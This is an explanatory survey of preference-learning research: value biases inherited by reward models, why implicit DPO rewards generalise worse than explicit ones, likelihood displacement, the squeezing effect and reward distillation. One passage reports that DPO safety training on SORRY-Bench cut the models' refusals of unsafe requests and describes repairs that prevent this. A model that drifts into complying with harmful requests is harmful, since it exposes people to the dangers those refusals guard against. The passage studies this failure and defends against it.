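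Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference was part of a wider pattern. They used a word list from psychology that separates agency (individual goals and ability) from communion (relationships with others). They ranked 263 of these words by reward on 54 prompts, half asking about the best thing ever and half about the worst.

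When prompted for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even so, the Llama group's top ten answers contained more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma group's top ten averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

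To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues ranked words by the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to them. The same split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This is the best evidence that the bias starts in pretraining, although it covers only 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

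They also treated the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities as a reward. A plain log-ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. On the original question, the reward that would turn the small instruction-tuned Gemma into the small instruction-tuned Llama was highest for "Freedom", lowest for a formatting symbol, and second lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

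Preference training reduces the inherited difference but does not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with the same settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both the Gemma and Llama reward models after training on 100,000 pairs.

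Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

The controlled runs all started from instruction-tuned models, so they show that a reward model inherits values from its starting model, but not how much of this comes from pretraining. Gemma and Llama differ in size and design as well as in training text. The tests used single words, though Christian and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found similar patterns in longer responses.

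These differences would not show up in preference accuracy. Nine of the ten reward models were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard when the researchers chose them, and the tenth was the best model of its size. A starting model can therefore influence which values a reward model favours even when the reward model has a high benchmark score.

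## Does an implicit reward generalise as well as a separate reward model?

An implicit reward fits its training pairs about as well as an explicit reward model does, but it is usually less accurate on new kinds of data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's preference accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

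The cause of this gap matters for the 2024 hypothesis about pretrained models. If the implicit reward makes poor use of what a language model represents, a pretrained model could contain everything it needs to judge responses and still learn badly from DPO.

### How large the gap is

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on one dataset, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. They repeated this with three training datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Arena (chatbot conversations with votes from users). The table shows preference accuracy averaged over the three.

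| Model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit reward, so the two were about equal. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90%. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward scored higher than the explicit model on new HH-RLHF pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but lower on other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

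An exception is Gemma-2B trained on Arena, where the implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit one on two other chat datasets and scored 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit reward. When the model was trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback instead, its implicit reward scored 6 to 7 points lower than the explicit one on RewardBench.

Datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied these separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests.

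A less accurate reward can also produce a worse language model. In iterative DPO, a model writes several answers to each new prompt, then trains on the pair made up of the answers a reward scores highest and lowest. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B with one round of ordinary DPO, which raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two further rounds of iterative DPO, with eight answers per prompt, raised it to 13.86% when an explicit reward model scored the answers, but only to 11.13% when the implicit reward did.

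### Is writing a good answer harder than judging one?

One explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because training has to make the language model more likely to write good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to score them. This assumes that good responses are harder to write than to recognise. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes this argument and reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

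Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, develop the argument furthest, though their question is why RLHF often produces better language models than DPO. They first prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same language model if the explicit and implicit reward models can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Training a separate reward model can't add information either, because it learns only from the same preference pairs.

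Swamy and colleagues then look for the condition that fails in practice. They find evidence that several explanations are incomplete, including the benefit of sampling from the model during training and the wider range of data that a reward model can use. They favour the hypothesis that a simple rule is often enough to judge answers, and that a simple rule is easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning would then have to search only among language models that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all language models. They say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

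Razin and colleagues show that the difficulty of writing good answers does not explain the gap in preference accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the underlying language model almost never writes a correct answer.

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, and the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

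For example, suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the factor is about 148. The new model ranks answers perfectly but still needs nearly 7 million attempts, on average, to write a correct one. This is possible because the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, and a very small probability can grow 148-fold and still be very small.

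The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested this on a task that is much easier to check than to solve: finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every network.

They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points and at least one such cycle. In every preference pair, the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected response listed the points in an order that did not form a cycle. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B.

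| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, but the language model it came from wrote no correct cycles when given one attempt at each training and test network. This was despite 15 passes through data that included correct answers for the training networks. Preference training had taught the model to separate chosen responses from rejected ones without making the chosen ones likely, which is possible because DPO rewards only the difference between them.

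Pythia-1B is a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, so such models can acquire an excellent implicit reward, at least for a narrow task with a fixed format and error-free labels.

This result does not refute Swamy and colleagues, because a model that ranks cycles perfectly but cannot write one is of little use to someone who wants a cycle. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why language models trained with DPO and RLHF differ, but they object to it as an explanation for differences in reward accuracy.

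### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an implicit reward depends too much on the exact tokens in a response. They derive this by working out how one training step on one preference pair changes the reward of a different response, $y'$, to a prompt $x'$.

To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the network's internal representations stay fixed and only its last layer learns. Write $h(x,y)$ for the representation of a prompt and response, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $c$ for the weight on the pair, as in DPO's gradient. The explicit reward then changes by

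$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, c\, \big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words matter only through their effect on the representation. Because representations are known to capture meaning, the reward can rise even for a response with entirely different words.

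For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x',y') \approx \eta\, c\, \beta^2 \big( S(y_w) - S(y_l) \big)$$

$$S(v) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \rho_{ij}(v)\, \big\langle h(x',y'_{<i}),\; h(x,v_{<j}) \big\rangle$$

The sums compare every position in $y'$ with every position in the training response $v$. Similar representations still matter, but each comparison now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens at those positions:

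$$\rho_{ij}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_i = v_j] - \pi(y'_i \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid x', y'_{<i}) + \sum_{t} \pi(t \mid x', y'_{<i})\, \pi(t \mid x, v_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's place. The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions agree. When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as it should. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, in which case similarity lowers the reward. This is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms usually are.

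To illustrate the effect, consider a prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with "yes" marked as chosen and "no" as rejected. The table gives invented probabilities and similarities for four one-word answers, and the resulting changes in reward up to a positive constant.

| Answer | Probability | Similarity to "yes" | Similarity to "no" | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
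|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Never | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward generalises to "sure" and "never", but the implicit reward lowers both by the same amount, because the probability that "yes" gains has to come from other tokens. The coefficient for "sure" is −0.4 against "yes" and −0.2 against "no", a difference of −0.2.

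Since "sure" and "never" lose equally, training gives the implicit reward no information about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that did not appear among the training responses, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations are well organised.

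*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes, as a remedy, removing the softmax, the step that turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. Under the same assumptions, this would leave only the first term of the coefficient. In the example, "sure" would then no longer lose reward, but it still wouldn't gain any from its similarity to "yes".

### The paraphrase test

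Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training all of each model's parameters. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

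| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. In learning to rank the original responses perfectly, the implicit reward had come to score disagreement higher in nearly every paraphrased pair. Higher and lower values of $\beta$ and of the learning rate gave similar results.

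The wording of the paraphrases may have contributed to such an extreme figure. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses. Training lowers the probability of "My" at the start of a response, which would lower the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases but not of the disagreeing ones, which begin with "I". This would be another case of relying on superficial tokens, so it supports the explanation, but different paraphrases might have given an accuracy nearer to 50%.

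### Results on real preference data

For the test on ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They then tested the rewards on new UltraFeedback pairs. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish, which changes the tokens but largely keeps the meaning. The remaining tests used mathematics and code, which also change the subject. Each test set had 200 pairs, and the table shows averages over the six models.

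| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one on every version of UltraFeedback. The gap was smaller after translation than after paraphrasing, although a translation shares fewer tokens with the original English. This only partly fits the explanation, because a reward that relied on tokens alone should have lost the most accuracy on the translations.

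When the subject changed, the implicit reward did better instead. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, it scored 22 points higher than the explicit reward model, which was close to chance. The implicit reward also did better on code.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. Both scored about 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which they treat as the same subject in a different form, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. On code, the implicit reward again did better, 74.0% to 60.4%. Neither did better than chance on UltraFeedback or its variants.

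An implicit reward is not worse at every kind of generalisation. Its reliance on tokens explains why it struggles with new wording, but not why it does better on code. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

The reversal may depend on how the rewards were trained. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model was 83.0% accurate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, compared with 71.7% for the implicit reward. The studies' results also differ on new UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 3 points and Razin and colleagues found more than 10.

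The amount of training data could explain some of this disagreement. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples and trained for one or two passes. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 and trained for five passes, after which both rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. A reward that fits a small dataset this closely can more easily rely on particular words, and has fewer varied examples to correct it. If so, more data would narrow the gap, although Lin and colleagues still found a gap on other datasets.

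Razin and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rule out two simpler explanations for the explicit reward model's advantage. The first is that an implicit reward adds up scores from every position in a response, while an explicit reward model normally uses only the representation at the end. The explicit model kept its advantage when it was trained on the average representation over all positions. The second is that the implicit reward uses a reference model, but removing the reference model and using log-probability alone did not help the implicit reward.

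Razin and colleagues also trained models for prompted judgement, which scores a response by the probability of "Yes". Like the implicit reward, this score comes from the model's own token probabilities, but it always uses the same token, which comes after the whole response. After training on UltraFeedback, prompted judgement averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated pairs, about the same as the explicit reward model's 66.5% and well above the implicit reward's 60.2%. The implicit reward's poorer generalisation therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

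### Can better training fix the implicit reward?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that the log-ratio formula is sound but that the usual training constrains it too little. They study reasoning, where developers want a score for each step of a solution. An implicit reward splits into a log-ratio for each token, but the usual training constrains only the total for the complete response. Many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the training data equally well, so a high score may go to formatting instead of to the step that solved the problem.

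Their method trains the reward on every partial solution. For the first $t$ tokens of a response, the score is the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training raises this score at every position if the final answer was correct and lowers it if the answer was wrong, so the method needs no labels for individual steps. A correct opening can still lead to a wrong answer, so the signal from a single solution is often misleading, but over many solutions it reflects how often a given opening leads to success.

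Gao and colleagues tested the new method with Qwen3-0.6B on ProcessBench, which measures how well a reward locates errors in written solutions. Its score, out of 100, reflects both missed errors and false alarms. The new method scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for a reward trained with DPO and 25.4 for an earlier method based on whether final answers were correct. The new reward also picked a correct answer from several candidates 28.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the DPO reward.

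These results show that an implicit reward can improve substantially without a separate scoring layer. They don't show that the new reward handles paraphrases well, because Gao and colleagues mainly tested it on reasoning steps. The new reward still consists of log-ratios for the response's own tokens, so Razin and colleagues' equations suggest it will have some of the same weakness.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways RLHF and DPO can differ. The first remains even with exact optimisation and depends on what the reward model and the language model can each represent. The second arises only because the training data is finite. Razin and colleagues note that the paper constructs a case in which an explicit reward model needs fewer examples than an implicit one, but the case relies on unusual forms of both.

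### What the paraphrase test suggests about pretrained models

Two of the four models in the paraphrase test, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, are pretrained. Before any preference training, Razin and colleagues found the direction in each model's representations that best separated the original chosen responses from the rejected ones, then checked whether it also ranked the paraphrases correctly. It did for 100% of the examples with the instruction-tuned models and about 97% with the pretrained ones.

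The pretrained models therefore already represented the relevant difference in a way that generalised to new wording, and explicit reward models built on them could use this representation where the implicit reward could not. This is evidence against the suggestion in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs* that pretrained models cannot represent the reward, at least for this distinction. The 97% figure may not carry over to ordinary preference data, because telling agreement from disagreement is much easier than telling a helpful answer from a slightly less helpful one.

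The implicit reward also generalised poorly in instruction-tuned models. Its accuracy on paraphrases averaged about 2% over all four models, so none of them can have averaged more than about 9%. Because instruction-tuned and pretrained models share this weakness, it cannot by itself explain why DPO helped one kind in 2024 and harmed the other. The weakness could still be more severe in one kind, because the coefficients in the update equation depend on each model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues do not compare those coefficients between the two kinds.

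Their tests on real preference data used only instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues' models were also instruction-tuned. Neither study measured the gap on ordinary preference data for a pretrained model such as LLaMA-1 or Mistral-7b. Measuring it would require training an explicit and an implicit reward from the same pretrained model on the same pairs, then repeating the comparison with its instruction-tuned version. If the explicit reward did equally well from both starting points and the implicit one did much worse from the pretrained model, the problem would be how DPO uses the model's representations. If both rewards did worse from the pretrained model, the 2024 hypothesis would look more plausible.

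## How can DPO make a model worse while its loss falls?

DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's since training began. If both responses become less likely, the loss still falls as long as the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

In the worked pair from earlier, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, with $\beta = 0.1$. If training lowers these log-probabilities to −60 and −90, the implicit rewards become −2.0 and −4.5, and the gap of 2.5 reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.079. But the model is now about 485 million times less likely to write the chosen response. Two much better outcomes would have exactly the same loss.

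| Chosen, after training | Rejected, after training | Implicit rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −50 | 2.0 and −0.5 | 0.079 |
| −40 | −70 | 0 and −2.5 | 0.079 |
| −60 | −90 | −2.0 and −4.5 | 0.079 |

SFT on the chosen response would penalize the change in the bottom row, because the SFT loss is the response's negative log-probability, which would rise from 40 to 60.

A fall of this kind is not always harmful. Any particular 40-token response is very unlikely to begin with, and a model can stop writing it word for word while still giving equally good answers. But the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so any probability these two responses lose goes to others, and the effect on the model depends on which ones gain.

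### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls as the loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long responses, interference between many training examples, or the SFT that usually comes first. To rule out most of these, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the preference pair was two words, such as "No" and "Never". OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B each had one pass of SFT, then 100 steps of DPO.

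The chosen word lost probability in every setting. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained probability.

Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two points in training, so it may overstate the lasting change. In the OLMo-1B runs, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, but by step 100 most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. With Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by 0.21 during training but finished about 0.84 above where it started. The catastrophic phase can therefore pass, but a model whose training stopped early would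 keep its effects.

### Why the opposite word can gain

A language model's last layer stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the network's internal representation of the text so far. When the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are single tokens, one step of DPO moves that representation in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Tokens whose vectors point in this direction gain probability, regardless of their meaning.

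Suppose a token's vector has only two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1), which points towards agreement. The values in the table are invented.

| Token | Vector | Probability | Inner product with (1, −1) | Push on its log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
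| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | 0.85 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | 0.05 | −4 | −2.3 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | 0.10 | 2 | +3.7 |

The last column is each token's inner product minus the probability-weighted average over all tokens, which is −1.7. The probability of "No" falls, but that of "Never" falls by a larger factor, so the loss falls while probability moves to "Yes".

Training also changes the vectors in the last layer, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only this layer is trained, on one pair of one-token responses, the chosen token's probability cannot fall. Displacement in this setting therefore comes from changes to the internal representation.

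For longer responses, the fall depends on how similar the chosen and rejected responses are in the model's representations. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the representations at every position in the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability. The score's formula simplifies an exact result in which every term has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because about 69% of them were positive in practice.

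The simplified score predicted the falls well in a test on UltraFeedback. Pairs were ranked by score, and DPO was run separately on five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Similarity in wording, which an earlier proposal gave as the cause of displacement, did not predict the falls.

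### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour a developer is trying to teach. Razin and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response; otherwise, a small reward model chose between them.

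After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on unseen requests dropped by similar amounts. The likely cause is that both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the preferred refusal as well as the rejected one, much as it did with "Never" and "No", and some of that probability goes to answers that comply.

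The size of the drop may depend on an unusually high learning rate. Razin and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the largest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. That is ten times the rate Saeidi and colleagues used for DPO on Mistral-7B. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may often be benign there.

### Repairs that protect the chosen response

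The most direct repair adds a likelihood term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fall from −40 to −60 in the opening example would add 2.0 to the loss. The wider gap between the responses lowers the loss by only 0.61, so the total would be higher than before training.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In terms of implicit rewards, its loss for one pair is

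$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)$$

In the opening example, $\hat r_w$ is −2.0, so $\lambda = 5$ changes the gap from 2.5 to −7.5 and the loss rises to 7.5. If the chosen response's log-probability stays at −40 or rises, the loss is the same as DPO's. An ordinary likelihood term would keep raising the chosen response's probability even when it had not fallen, which brings back some of SFT's imitation.

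In the refusal experiment, an added likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the training pairs raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The filter has to be strict, because refusal rates dropped again when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

DPO also worked without displacement when each pair contained a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal. This comparison is less controlled because those runs used one fifth of the learning rate.

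### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also start in the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that training a model to make an already unlikely token less likely raises the probability of the most likely token and lowers that of nearly every other. They call this the squeezing effect.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes the third one down. The derivative of the third token's log-probability is 0.99 with respect to its own logit, −0.90 with respect to the first token's logit and −0.09 with respect to the second's. One unit step in the opposite direction changes the distribution as follows.

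| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 |
| Second | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.043 |
| Third | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Although the step targets only the third token, the second token loses half its probability. The second token's logit rises, but the first token's logit rises ten times as much.

The effect depends on pushing down an unlikely token when one other token is much more likely than the rest. If the same step pushed down the first token instead, the probabilities would be 0.882, 0.107 and 0.011, so both of the other tokens would gain. If the starting probabilities were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, pushing down the third token would raise the first two equally.

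DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the squeeze. Suppose the second token in the table is the chosen one and the third is the rejected one. The two pushes on the first token's logit then cancel exactly, the second token's logit rises by 1, and its probability grows from 0.09 to 0.213. Squeezing can lower the chosen response's probability only if the two pushes act in different contexts. They usually do in real text, because the responses have different contexts after the first word where they differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in full responses.

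They therefore tested it on Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and tracked the probabilities of many other responses, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses and answers to unrelated questions. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely. The probability of the chosen response often rose at first and then fell, though more slowly than the probabilities of its paraphrases.

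To find which tokens had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the most likely next token at every position in the chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, DPO raised the total log-probability of these tokens from −113 to −63. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen response by less, from −130 to −90. DPO had strengthened whatever the model already favoured, which need not be what people prefer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability in this way could also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. Eight passes is more than usual for DPO, so an ordinary run would show less of this effect.

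DPO's weight on each pair shrinks as the gap widens, but it may not shrink soon enough to prevent squeezing. In the opening example, the weight is still 0.08 after the rejected response has fallen to −90. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to this remaining push on "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

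The squeezing effect also occurs outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to give the model SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. The DPO loss stays the same. The comparison model had SFT on the chosen responses only, followed by the same DPO. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred answers from the model that had SFT on both.

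| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, training on the worse responses made the model slightly worse, as expected. After DPO, it did better, although the judges disagree considerably about how much.

### Why implicit rewards can grow without limit

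The DPO loss allows harmful changes, and it has no minimum at which training would stop making them. Most preference datasets have one label per pair. With a single label, the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model is a preference that holds 100% of the time, which requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows.

| Gap between implicit rewards | Loss | Relative shift in log-probability, β = 0.1 | Relative shift in log-probability, β = 0.5 |
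|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.079 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 100 | 20 |

If four people had labelled the pair and three had preferred the chosen response, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and widening the gap further would raise it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ does not prevent this runaway growth, even though it sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, $\beta$ only multiplies the gap, so it affects how fast the model moves away from the reference but not where it ends up.

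Their proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust the probability of each response separately. Under these conditions, a model approaches the minimum loss whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability and the chosen ones keep some, however little. Nearly all the probability can then go to responses that never appeared in training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses. A model that assigns 20% to the chosen one, nothing to the rejected one and 80% to the third has a DPO loss of zero. SFT reaches zero loss only when the chosen response has 100%.

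Real networks share parameters between responses, so training cannot adjust each one freely, and it stops after a limited number of steps. Fisch and colleagues argue that the theorem's assumptions are still fairly realistic, because models have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer labels. The theorem establishes that the loss permits these bad solutions, but not how often training reaches them.

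The KL penalty in DPO's derivation can balance only a finite reward, but with one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows toward infinity.

### Matching a finite reward instead

Fisch and colleagues' repair brings back the explicit reward model. They train one on the preference data, score both responses with it, and then train the language model to reproduce the difference between the scores:

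$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = \Big(\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

This method is called reward distillation. If the explicit reward model scores the two responses 3.0 and 1.5, their implicit rewards should differ by 1.5. The gap of 2.5 in the opening example would be too large, so training would reduce it. A developer can compute all the reward model's scores in advance, which keeps the procedure almost as simple as DPO.

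The explicit reward model must also avoid extreme scores, since it learns from the same single labels. Fisch and colleagues argue that a reward model is much easier to restrain than a language model trained by DPO. They also propose a cautious version that trains against several plausible reward models and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one.

Distillation did about as well as DPO and identity preference optimisation when the preference data was unbiased, but significantly better when it was biased, especially in its cautious version. So distillation has an advantage mainly when the labels contain a misleading pattern that DPO would follow too far.

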